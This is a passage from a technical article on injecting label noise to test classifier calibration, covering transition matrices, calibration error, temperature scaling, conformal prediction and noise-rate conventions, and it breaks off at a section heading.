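# Label-noise injection as a test of classifier calibration: smooth decline or collapse in particular classes

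## What the test does and the idea behind it

Label-noise injection tests a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, by deliberately changing a known share of the labels in the data and observing the effect on the model. Researchers have long used it to measure how much accuracy a training method loses when some labels are wrong. It can also test whether the model stays calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right.

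In a hypothetical example, an engineer trains a ten-class image classifier four times on the same photographs, with 0, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the training labels changed to another class. After each run, she tests the model on photographs with unchanged labels and measures the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy for each class. In nine classes, the gap grows from about 3 percentage points to 9, 18 and then 36. In the tenth, "deer", it grows from 3 to 10, 41 and then 52. She plots each class's gap against the share of changed labels to get ten noise-response curves. Nine climb steadily, but the deer curve jumps between 10 and 20 per cent. If the jump is larger than the expected curve and sampling error allow, the class has collapsed. She still has to work out what, if anything, she can infer about the deer class from the jump.

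### Label noise and the transition matrix

Label noise means labels that differ from the true class, whether by accident or by design. Injected noise is the noise the engineer adds, at a rate she knows. Existing noise was in the data before she began, and she usually does not know its rate, which can be high and vary widely between classes. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages of the standard benchmark for sorting documents into 16 categories and found about 10.5 per cent of the labels wrong, ranging from 1.5 per cent for résumés to 31.3 per cent for letters.

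The classes in such data already have different error rates before any noise is injected. Suppose a tester changes one label in ten at random, and that the audit's rates are shares of the pages filed under each category. The share of wrong labels would rise from 1.5 to about 11 per cent among pages originally filed as résumés, and from 31 to about 38 per cent among those originally filed as letters.

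The noise rate here is the probability that the tester changes a label to a different class. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) gives two conventions for noise that spreads evenly over the classes. The replacement label comes either from the other classes only or from all classes, including the original. With ten classes, a stated rate of 20 per cent under the second convention changes only 18 per cent of the labels on average, because each replacement has a one-in-ten chance of matching the original label.

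Researchers use a transition matrix, T, to describe which classes the changed labels move to, since a noise rate alone does not specify this. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) defines entry (i, j) as the probability that an example of true class i carries the recorded label j, so each row adds up to 1. *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, a set of teaching slides by Gala, gives two five-class matrices with very different patterns. One has 0.8 down the diagonal and 0.05 everywhere else. In the other, 40 per cent of docks are labelled "rock", while every rock keeps its own label.

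We can use the matrix to calculate how noise changes the label probabilities for a single input. Suppose a blurred photograph has a 0.6 probability of showing a cat, 0.3 a dog and 0.1 a fox. These values are the clean posterior, which is the probability of each true class given the input. Now suppose 20 per cent of labels change, half to each of the other two classes.

| True class | Recorded as cat | Recorded as dog | Recorded as fox |
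|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Fox | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The noisy posterior is the probability of each recorded label given the same input. To get the entry for "cat", go down the first column and weight each number by the probability of its true class: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.52. The other columns give 0.31 for dog and 0.17 for fox. In matrix form,

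noisy posterior = Tᵀ × clean posterior,

where Tᵀ is the transpose of T, the matrix with rows and columns swapped. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, write it this way. Others index the matrix the other way round, with the recorded label first, among them *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (2024), and their formula then has no transpose. The quantity is the same, but a tester who copies a matrix from one paper and a formula from another will inject the wrong noise.

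In the example, "cat" stays in the lead with a smaller margin. This holds generally for evenly spread noise below the point where the labels become useless. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states that such noise leaves the decision boundary where it was. Noise that favours particular wrong labels can move the boundary. If 30 per cent of cats are relabelled as dogs and nothing else changes, the noisy posterior for the same photograph is 0.42 for cat, 0.48 for dog and 0.10 for fox, so the best guess about the recorded label is now "dog".

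Label noise affects calibration because a network trained on noisy labels without correction learns to predict those labels, as Patrini and colleagues point out. Feng and colleagues prove that a model that fits the noisy distribution perfectly outputs the noisy posterior, and so is miscalibrated with respect to the true classes. Under the even noise, such a model would give the blurred photograph a 0.52 probability of being a cat, but 60 per cent of similar photographs would actually show cats. Injecting noise into training labels is therefore expected to cause some miscalibration, even when nothing is wrong with the model. Real networks produce different curves because they train on finite data and can memorise individual wrong labels.

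### Confidence, calibration and how to measure the gap

A model's confidence in an answer is the largest class probability it gives for that input. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with an example. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, then 80 should be correct. The same must hold at every other confidence level.

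No finite test set has enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check this, so the usual practice is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. Within each bin one compares the average confidence with the accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy over all n predictions. It is positive when the model is overconfident on balance and negative when it is underconfident.

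A small reliability table, with invented figures for 100 predictions, shows both at work.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence − accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.90 | 40 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

The first bin contributes 20/100 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the ECE, the second nothing, and the third 50/100 × 0.10 = 0.05, for a total of 0.07, or 7 points. Mean confidence over the whole table is 0.76 and accuracy is 0.73, a signed gap of only +3 points, because the first bin's underconfidence cancels part of the third bin's overconfidence. The ECE adds the size of each bin's gap, so these errors don't cancel, but it discards their direction, which matters a great deal in a noise sweep.

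In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) ran a real sweep with the same four doses as the made-up case. Their model, Laya, reads a short text and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They trained it on 2,818 examples written by a language model and scored it on 1,065 others whose labels they left untouched. They injected evenly spread noise.

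| Share of labels to change | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.9 | 7.0 | +6.6 |
| 10% | 86.7 | 6.4 | −4.6 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 13.1 | −12.3 |
| 40% | 78.1 | 24.4 | −24.3 |

Making a tenth of the labels wrong left accuracy and ECE almost unchanged, but it moved the signed gap by 11 points, from clear overconfidence to underconfidence. Models often start out overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was far more confident than accurate, while an old five-layer one was close to calibrated. A little noise can therefore make a model look better calibrated than it was with clean labels, because it moves the gap toward zero.

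Khan and Misri's sweep has two weaknesses as a calibration test. They made only one run at each noise level above zero, so we can't tell how much the curve would vary with another random seed. Their training software also sets aside some of the training examples to adjust the model's probabilities afterwards. Those examples contained wrong labels too, so the noise affected both the training and the adjustment, and no run separates the two effects.

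These figures also pool all the classes, which can hide the collapse of a single class that the test is meant to find. In the ten-class case at 20 per cent noise, if each class has equally many predictions, nine classes are underconfident by 18 points and deer is overconfident by 41, then the pooled signed gap is about −12 points (arithmetic). That is closer to zero than the −18 of a model in which all ten classes behave alike, so the collapse makes the pooled calibration look better. The test therefore needs a separate curve for each class, and there is more than one way to define what belongs to a class.

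### The claim under test

Under the test's rule for reading those curves, a model is treated as healthy if its calibration worsens smoothly as the injected noise rises. If one class collapses while the rest decline gradually, that class is assumed to have either bad labels or fragile features. Bad labels are those that were already wrong before the injection, or that belong to examples so ambiguous that no single label is right. Features are the internal quantities that a model computes from an input and uses to score the classes. They are fragile when the model recognises a class by a narrow or accidental cue that a modest disturbance can disrupt.

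Researchers do treat gradual change under label noise as a good sign. *IntroConformal* (2026) tests a threshold that decides when a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, should abstain from making a claim. The experiment flips 5, 10 and 15 per cent of the labels used to set that threshold. The measured risk of error stays below the 10 per cent target throughout, and falls from 5.4 per cent to under 0.1 per cent, but the system becomes less useful. The paper concludes that the guarantee "degrades gracefully". That conclusion covers one guarantee under one kind of noise, and does not show that the model is reliable overall.

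The audit of RVL-CDIP shows that one dataset can contain both wrong labels and unintended cues to the category. By reviewing documents, Larson and Leach found that 31 per cent of the labels among letters were wrong. They also found identification codes, left over from litigation, on 92 per cent of the pages. A classifier given only features of those codes reached 69 per cent accuracy over the 16 categories, and a state-of-the-art model lost 11 points when they removed the codes. The injection test is instead meant to detect signs of such defects from the shape of a curve, which takes a few training runs.

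The rule rests on the assumptions that a sound model declines smoothly as labels get worse, and that a collapse has a single cause that a tester can identify.

### Where the parts come from

The test takes the transition matrix, and the practice of corrupting clean datasets at chosen rates, from research on learning from noisy labels. Patrini and colleagues, for example, corrupted the labels of handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews to test their corrections for noisy training. More recent work tries to make the errors resemble those of human labellers, who mislabel some examples more often than others. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) does this by degrading the inputs, and argues that existing benchmarks give little help in studying how a particular source of ambiguity, such as blur or a hidden object, affects a classifier.

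The measurements come from work on probability calibration, where researchers long assumed that labels were clean. Penso reports finding no earlier research on adjusting a network's confidence with noisy validation labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that several people relabelled by hand, with no injected noise. Adjusting a model's probabilities to fit those people's answers lowered the ECE measured against the same answers but raised the ECE measured against the dataset's original labels. A calibration curve can therefore go up or down depending on which labels the tester scores against.

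The third source, dataset auditing, offers a way to follow up on a collapse. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) use a model's predicted probabilities to estimate which recorded labels are wrong and what the correct labels are. They estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were labelled "projectile". This kind of audit looks for existing errors directly, without injecting new ones.

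A literature search found no standard protocol that combines these parts into a class-by-class test of calibration. Related studies inject different amounts of noise at different stages. Khan and Misri corrupted training labels at 10, 20 and 40 per cent. The *IntroConformal* experiment stopped at 15 per cent and left the training labels alone. *LWCal* (2026), which studies classifiers for tabular data, corrupts 10 to 40 per cent of the labels used for recalibration and treats 40 per cent as the point where those labels become too inconsistent to be useful. These choices are reasonable for each study's purpose, but calibration that declines smoothly up to 15 per cent noise may collapse at 40. A test that adds noise only at the recalibration step also cannot show how the same noise would affect the features a model learns in training.

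## Choosing which labels to change: training, calibration or test

Developers use labels at three points in building a classifier. Training labels shape the model's weights and therefore the features it computes. Many teams also use labels from a held-out calibration set to adjust the trained model's confidence. Test labels serve only to score the result. A tester can inject the same 20 per cent of noise at any of these points and see calibration worsen each time, but the curves measure different effects, depending on whether the noise changed the model's training, the confidence adjustment or only the scoring.

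Changing the training labels tests how the model learns, changing the calibration labels tests the later adjustment of its confidence, and changing the test labels tests only the measurement, because the model stays the same. The engineer in the deer example changed only the training labels. The other two choices still matter, because a tester who corrupts a whole dataset before splitting it unintentionally adds noise to all three sets. Simple arithmetic is enough to predict most of the effects of noise in the calibration and test labels.

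### Changed test labels

Take a bin of predictions with true accuracy A, and change each test label with probability e to one of the other K − 1 classes, chosen evenly. The model's answers stay the same, and so does the bin's mean confidence. A prediction can now match its recorded label in two ways. Either the model was right and the label survived, with probability (1 − e)A, or the model was wrong and the label happened to change to the model's wrong answer, with probability e(1 − A)/(K − 1). Penso adds the two to get the observed accuracy, Ã:

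Ã = (1 − e)A + e(1 − A)/(K − 1)

With ten classes, 20 per cent noise and a true accuracy of 0.9, the bin's expected accuracy against the noisy labels is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1/9 = 0.722. If its mean confidence is 0.9, the bin was perfectly calibrated before the injection and now looks overconfident by about 0.18.

Rearranging the formula shows what shape of curve to expect:

Ã − 1/K = (1 − eK/(K − 1)) × (A − 1/K)

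The noise moves observed accuracy in every bin the same fraction of the way toward 1/K, the level of random guessing. The signed gap therefore rises linearly with e, and only sampling error can produce a jump. The rise is steeper where the model is more accurate. By calculation, 20 per cent noise adds 18 points of apparent overconfidence to a bin with accuracy 0.9 and 9 points to a bin with accuracy 0.5. The same holds for all the predictions of one class, so the class that the model predicts most accurately shows the steepest rise. The ECE can still bend, because the signed gap of a bin that starts out underconfident passes through zero as it rises.

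A tester who knows e can undo the effect:

A = (Ã − e/(K − 1)) / (1 − e − e/(K − 1))

She doesn't need to know which labels are wrong, because calibration depends only on the average accuracy in each bin. But correcting for the noise makes her estimate less precise. In a bin of 50 predictions with true accuracy 0.9, the standard error of the accuracy is about 4 points with clean labels and about 8 points after correction from labels with 20 per cent noise (arithmetic). The corrected accuracy can even fall below 0 or above 1, in which case Penso's algorithm sets it to the nearer limit.

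Noise that favours particular wrong labels needs the full transition matrix. Let M be the bin's confusion matrix, whose entry (r, s) is the share of predictions for which the model answered r and the true class was s. The accuracy is the sum of the diagonal, or trace, of M. If the noise depends only on the true class, the confusion matrix against the noisy labels is

M̃ = MT, and so A = trace(M̃T⁻¹)

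provided that T has an inverse. A made-up bin of 300 predictions shows the effect of relabelling 30 per cent of cats as dogs. The right-hand columns give expected counts.

| Model's answer | True cat | True dog | True fox | Recorded cat | Recorded dog | Recorded fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 | 8 | 2 | 63 | 35 | 2 |
| Dog | 15 | 80 | 5 | 10.5 | 84.5 | 5 |
| Fox | 3 | 7 | 90 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 90 |

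Accuracy on "cat" answers appears to drop from 90 to 63 per cent. On "dog" answers it appears to rise from 80 to 84.5 per cent, because some cats that the model mistook for dogs now carry the label "dog". The model has not changed, but it looks badly overconfident on "cat" and better than it was on "dog". Multiplying by T⁻¹ reverses this. It divides the "recorded cat" column by 0.7 to recover the true cats, then subtracts 30 per cent of those cats from the "recorded dog" column.

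The right-hand side of the table follows entirely from the left-hand side and T. When the noise depends only on the true class, the model's existing confusion matrix therefore determines the expected change in every bin and every class. Injecting the noise provides no new information about the features, and a tester could get the same curve without the sampling error by multiplying the confusion matrix by T.

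The formula fails if the noise depends on the individual input. For example, if the tester changes labels more often on blurred photographs than on sharp ones, the wrong labels are concentrated where the model already makes mistakes, and T alone no longer describes them. She can still calculate the effect from the stored predictions and the probabilities she used to change each label, but she still learns nothing about how the model recognises a class.

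The formula is more useful in the other direction, to ask how much test-label error would by itself produce a gap that the tester has already seen. Suppose the model is in fact calibrated, so that its true accuracy A equals its mean confidence. Solving for the noise rate gives

e = (A − Ã)(K − 1)/(KA − 1)

If a ten-class model answers "deer" with mean confidence 0.90 but has a measured accuracy of 0.80 on those answers, an error rate of about 11 per cent (0.10 × 9/8) in the test labels could explain the whole gap. Some published benchmarks have error rates that high, so an evaluator should check the deer labels before blaming the model. At the same confidence, a gap of 41 points would require about 46 per cent of the labels to be wrong, which is much harder to believe.

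Existing errors in the test labels are also a poor explanation for a jump between two noise levels in a training sweep. The tester scores every model against the same labels, so if those errors are evenly spread, e in the formula stays the same. Their contribution to the gap can then change only in proportion to the model's accuracy, shrinking as accuracy falls.

### Changed calibration labels and temperature scaling

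A network computes one raw score per class and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling, a standard way to adjust a finished network's confidence, first divides every score by the same positive number, the temperature τ:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the score for class i. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.84 at τ = 1 and 0.63 at τ = 2. Changing τ doesn't change the order of the classes, so it affects confidence but not accuracy. Engineers choose τ on the calibration set, either by maximising the model's probability for the recorded labels or by minimising a calibration error directly.

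Wrong labels in the calibration set lower the observed accuracy of each bin, just as they do in a test set. The fitting procedure then raises τ to remove the apparent overconfidence. In the bin with true accuracy 0.9, a perfect fit would lower confidence to 0.72, leaving the model underconfident by 18 points against clean test labels. Noise in the calibration labels therefore makes the model underconfident, whereas the same noise in the test labels only makes a sound model look overconfident.

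Penso measured this on three collections of medical images, training the networks on clean labels and adding noise only to the calibration set, at a known rate of 20 per cent spread evenly over the other classes. The table gives results for ResNet-50 only, averaged over three trained models. The error measure is adaptive ECE, which puts an equal number of predictions into each bin. The last column gives A − Ã, the fall in observed accuracy that the formula predicts, calculated for this report from each network's accuracy.

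| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | No adjustment | τ from clean labels | τ from noisy labels | Noise-aware τ | Predicted A − Ã |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions, 7 classes) | 91.1 | 3.51 | 1.98 | 18.75 | 3.04 | 17.9 |
| ChestX-ray14 (chest X-rays, 15 classes) | 65.8 | 4.59 | 1.63 | 11.81 | 1.52 | 12.7 |
| PathMNIST (colon tissue, 9 classes) | 86.0 | 11.50 | 2.23 | 13.00 | 2.42 | 16.8 |

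On the skin images, adjusting with noisy labels made the network's calibration error more than five times as high as with no adjustment. The simple formula predicts the measured error to within about a point on two of the datasets. On the tissue images the error was smaller than predicted, so the fitted temperature must not have lowered confidence all the way to the noisy accuracy. Adjustments with more parameters can do even worse. Matrix scaling, which recombines all the class scores with a fitted matrix, had a calibration error of 27.35 on the tissue images.

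Penso also varied the noise from 0 to 40 per cent, and the temperature fitted to the noisy labels rose linearly. The features were identical at every noise level, so a tester could not infer from the smoothness of the resulting calibration curve that the features were sound.

The noise-aware method in the table corrects each bin's accuracy with the inverse formula before it chooses τ. On the X-rays and tissue images, it did about as well as using clean labels. On the skin images, its advantage over no adjustment, 3.04 against 3.51, is well within the variation between the three trained models. It also worked with other known noise matrices, including one that moved labels only to adjacent classes and one with random entries.

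The method was less dependable when Penso had to estimate the noise matrix. In a second set of experiments, the training and calibration labels were both noisy, and the training procedure estimated T. On the chest X-rays, the noise-aware adjustment gave an adaptive ECE of 12.8 at 5 per cent noise, against 5.9 for ordinary temperature scaling on the same noisy labels. It was also worse at 10 per cent noise (9.7 against 6.8) and better only at 20 per cent (7.3 against 12.0). With the true matrix, the error stayed between 4.3 and 4.7 at all three levels. Penso attributes the failure to the lack of any reliable way to estimate a noise matrix from unbalanced classes. More than 60 per cent of the X-rays belong to a single class, "no finding". When Penso removed that class, the estimated matrix gave better results than ordinary scaling at all three levels.

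A tester who injects noise knows the injected matrix exactly, but not the errors already in the labels. If T₀ describes the existing noise and T₁ the injected noise, the combined matrix is T₀T₁. Multiplying by the inverse of T₁ alone recovers the accuracy against the original labels, including their mistakes. To recover the accuracy against the true classes, she would also need T₀, and Penso's chest X-rays show that an estimate of T₀ can be badly wrong.

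### Prediction sets and error thresholds

Some systems use calibration labels to decide how many answers to give, or whether to answer at all. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that return a set of classes guaranteed to contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. In a simple version, the engineer looks up the model's probability for each calibration example's recorded label. If 90 per cent of those probabilities are at least 0.15, the system's sets will include every class with a probability of 0.15 or more. The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, as long as the calibration and test examples come from the same distribution.

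A wrong label usually has a low probability under the model. When the calibration set contains many wrong labels, the cut-off has to fall to include enough of them, so the prediction sets grow. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022), to its authors' knowledge the first analysis of the problem, suggests developing more noise-robust scores as future work. Penso later measured how large the sets become when 20 per cent of calibration labels are replaced with labels drawn at random from all the classes, including the original. The target coverage was 90 per cent, and each figure is an average over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves.

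| Dataset | Classes | Average set, clean labels | Average set, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 6.5 | 50.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 14.9 | 99.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 16.6 | 502.6 |

The prediction sets grew to contain about half of all the classes, and they included the true class more than 99 per cent of the time. This happened because the system must cover 90 per cent of the noisy labels, and covering every label that the noise left unchanged accounts for only 80 per cent. The other 10 points must come from the 20 per cent of labels that are random. Half of those random labels must therefore fall inside the sets, which requires the average set to contain half the classes.

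More generally, when the noise rate e exceeds the permitted miss rate α, the average prediction set must contain at least a share 1 − α/e of the classes. For ImageNet with a 90 per cent coverage target, this formula gives a minimum of zero classes at 10 per cent noise, 500 at 20 per cent and 750 at 40 per cent. On a plot of set size at these noise rates, the minimum alone produces a steep jump between 10 and 20 per cent. The jump depends on the chosen target and is not evidence about any class's labels or features.

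Human labelling errors do less damage than random ones. Penso ran the same kind of procedure on CIFAR-10N, the relabelled photographs, using three sets of individual annotators' labels. Their noise rates, measured in the same way as the injected rate, were between 19 and 20 per cent. With a score based only on the label's probability, the average prediction set held between 1.7 and 2.2 classes, compared with 5.1 under injected noise. This is probably because people confuse a cat with a dog more often than with a lorry, and the model also gives the similar class a fairly high probability, so the cut-off doesn't fall as far.

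Here too, a tester who knows the noise rate can correct for it by subtracting the share of random labels that a given cut-off would admit. This gives an estimate of how often the sets contain the true class. On ImageNet, the correction brought the average set back to 16.7 classes with 90.0 per cent coverage. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, had earlier proposed correcting each example's score instead. They report much smaller sets than competing methods on medical images, at the required coverage. In the thesis's ImageNet test, however, this kind of score still gave sets of about 276 classes.

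*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the correction to systems that update their cut-off as new labels arrive. In expectation, the corrected loss equals the loss under clean labels, so the noise no longer biases coverage. The analysis assumes uniform noise at a known rate, which suits an injection experiment better than data with unknown errors.

The 2022 paper also did not settle whether methods that control other kinds of error, such as the share of false claims in a text, withstand label noise. The abstention threshold in *IntroConformal* comes from one such method. The system splits a description of a photograph into claims, scores each claim and removes those below the threshold. It abstains when no claim remains. The researchers set the threshold on 400 images and tested it on another 100, averaging over 20 random draws of the noise. The last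 column below is worked out from their procedure.

| Labels flipped | Threshold | Measured risk (%) | Responses withheld (%) | Minimum withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 5.4 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2 | 53.5 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1 | 67.8 | 54 |
| 15% | 0.964 | under 0.1 | 77.1 | 69 |

Even if the system keeps only true claims, flipping 15 per cent of labels will make about 15 per cent of those claims look false. The procedure aims for a risk of 10 per cent but adds a margin of 5.4 points because it uses only 400 images, so the apparent risk must be below 4.6 per cent. A withheld response counts as zero risk, so the system must withhold at least 69 per cent of responses to bring the average down from 15 per cent to 4.6. Much of the increase in withheld responses at the higher noise levels would therefore occur even in a system that never kept a false claim.

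Counting withheld responses as zero also makes the risk look lower. Dividing the reported risk by the share of responses the system gave yields 7.2 per cent with clean labels and about 2.6 per cent at 5 per cent noise. The risk still falls, so the extra caution does remove false claims, but it also removes more than half of the responses.

Noise in calibration labels does not always make the threshold more cautious. *IntroConformal* covers only symmetric flips and warns that systematic errors could make the threshold too permissive. If annotators often mark false claims as true but seldom mark true claims as false, the system looks safer than it is and the threshold falls.

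The curve can also stay flat. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) built a detector for false statements by language models. It compares the model's uncertainty at each word with a reference distribution computed from answers labelled as correct. They flipped up to 50 per cent of the calibration labels in 80 combinations of model and dataset, and the median AUROC (the chance that a false answer gets a higher score than a correct one) stayed at about 0.653. A version of the detector that uses no labels also scores 0.653, which suggests that the labels contributed almost nothing even before any were flipped, although Villani and colleagues describe the result as remarkable robustness. AUROC measures ranking, not calibration, but a tester can check a flat calibration curve in the same way, by rerunning the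 adjustment without labels, or with fully random ones, and seeing whether anything changes.

### Changed training labels

Only noise in the training labels can change the features a classifier learns, so an experiment about fragile features has to add noise to those labels. This takes the most compute of the three options, because each noise level needs a new training run, or several if the tester wants to know how much the curve varies by chance. The curves are also harder to predict, because the classifier can memorise the wrong labels.

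Penso's second set of experiments shows why the calibration labels should stay clean in such a sweep. With 20 per cent noise in both the training and calibration labels, the networks for skin images reached 89.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.9 per cent after clean training. Their adaptive ECE before any adjustment was 4.8, up from 4.0. Choosing a temperature with the noisy calibration labels raised it to 19.1, while choosing one with clean labels lowered it to 3.6. The adjustment with noisy labels therefore caused nearly all of the increase in ECE, but a tester who saw only the final 19.1 would probably have blamed the training. The sweep by Khan and Misri has the same ambiguity.

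Penso's training method estimated the noise matrix and corrected for it. Ordinary training lacks this correction, so Penso's figures do not show that training in general is this resistant to noise.

For the class-by-class test, the tester should therefore split the data first and corrupt only the training part. If the system includes a temperature step, she should first plot the probabilities from before that step, since they show the effect of training alone. A second curve, with the temperature refitted to clean labels at each noise level, helps to distinguish a shift across all classes from a shift in particular ones. Because the temperature is a single number for the whole model, it can correct much of a loss of confidence shared by all classes. It can't correct a class that has become overconfident, as deer did, while the others have become underconfident. If the deer curve still differs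 from the others after the refit, a general change in confidence doesn't fully explain the difference.

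## Choosing the kind and amount of noise

A tester who corrupts only the training labels must still choose which wrong labels to use and how many. Two kinds of noise at the same rates can give very different curves, because a model can average out errors spread evenly over the data more easily than errors concentrated on one kind of input. Other kinds of noise suit narrower questions, but uniform noise is the natural choice for a first sweep because it treats every class alike. Any difference between two classes' curves must then come from the data, the model or chance.

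### Five kinds of noise

Uniform noise at rate e has a matrix with 1 − e on the diagonal and e/(K − 1) everywhere else, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and 20 per cent noise, each row has one entry of 0.8 and nine of about 0.022. Because every class gets the same treatment, uniform noise can be used to test whether any class reacts differently. However, *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes it as an unlikely model of real errors, though still the main baseline for experiments.

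Directed noise from one class to another changes a single row of the matrix. The deer row might have 1 − e for "deer" and e for "horse", while every other class keeps its own label. This tests how well the model separates two classes that annotators could confuse. But it corrupts only the deer labels, so the deer curve will differ from the others even in a sound model.

To compare all the classes, the tester has to redirect labels from every class. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe two common schemes in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. One moves labels from each class to the next in the list, and from the last to the first. The other pairs the classes and swaps labels within each pair at equal rates. The first scheme's targets depend on the order of the list, so in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, cat labels change to deer and frog labels to horse.

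Some classes form a scale, such as grades of disease, and annotators mostly err by one step. The matrix then has entries only on and beside the diagonal. At 20 per cent noise:

| True grade | Recorded none | Recorded mild | Recorded moderate | Recorded severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

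Moving labels only to adjacent grades shows whether the model can still tell those grades apart, but it affects the classes unequally. If the four grades are equally common, 20 per cent of the labels in each are changed, and changes from the middle grades are split evenly between their neighbours, then 27 per cent of "mild" labels are wrong but only 11 per cent of "none" labels. The curves for middle and end grades can therefore differ because of the injected noise rather than features or existing errors.

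For a random matrix, the tester draws the off-diagonal entries of each row at random and scales them to add up to e. She then repeats the sweep with several such matrices to check whether a result depends on one particular pattern of confusion. The entries in a row may not vary much, though. If she draws nine entries from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, by rough arithmetic the class with the largest entry receives only about a fifth of the changed labels on average, compared with a ninth under uniform noise. Sending each class's changed labels to one or two randomly chosen classes gives a stronger contrast.

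Instance-dependent noise gives each example its own matrix, T(x), to test what happens when errors fall mostly on certain inputs. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* uses a pool of classifiers to label degraded copies of the inputs, then averages their probabilities to get each example's label distribution. An optional filter keeps only the inputs that every classifier labelled correctly before the degradation, so that any later disagreement can be attributed to the blur or the missing data, but it can unbalance the classes. The tester sets the severity of the degradation and cannot set the noise rate directly.

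The labelling classifiers may also rely on the same cues as the model under test, which is a worse problem for a calibration test. A class with fragile features would then receive more wrong labels than the others, and its steeper curve might only reflect the extra noise. The tester should therefore choose the affected inputs by a measure independent of the model, and report the actual noise rate for each class.

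Some papers use another set of names, which *Learning with Confidence* (de Vries and Thierens, 2024) takes from earlier work. "Noisy completely at random" means the noise depends on neither class nor input, "noisy at random" means it depends on the class, and "noisy not at random" covers all other noise.

### What a published noise rate means

Both of the conventions that Penso distinguishes for uniform noise are common in earlier work, as *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification* (2020) notes. If the tester redraws a share p of the labels from all K classes, the true noise rate is

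e = p(K − 1)/K

as *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) derives. For ten classes, e = 0.9p, and the conversion looks like this.

| Stated rate | Labels changed if the original is excluded | Labels changed if the original is allowed | Share to redraw for the stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 18% | 22.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 36% | 44.4% |
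| 80% | 80% | 72% | 88.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 100% |

The formula printed in a paper can be wrong. The 2020 survey names the two conventions "symm-inc" and "symm-exc" but gives η/(C − 1) as the entry for both, where η is the stated rate and C is the number of classes. Under symm-inc the denominator should be C, because otherwise the probabilities of the redrawn labels would add up to more than η. Counting the changed labels in the output shows which convention was used.

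With directed noise, a stated rate may refer to one class or to the whole dataset. *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) gives a typical map for CIFAR-10 that relabels cats as dogs, deer as horses and birds as airplanes. If those were the only changes, a rate of 40 per cent in each source class would mislabel 12 per cent of the whole dataset, since each class is a tenth of it. Uniform noise at 40 per cent would mislabel more than three times as many images.

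The same paper also defines a class's noise rate by its incoming errors, as the chance that an example of some other class receives its label. If 40 per cent of the cats in a balanced ten-class dataset become "dog" and nothing else changes, arithmetic gives a noise rate of 40 per cent for cats, 4 per cent for the dataset and 4.4 per cent for dogs on the incoming definition. It also shows that 29 per cent of the "dog" labels are wrong. A tester avoids confusion between these figures by publishing the full matrix and the class sizes.

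### Thresholds for the best possible classifier

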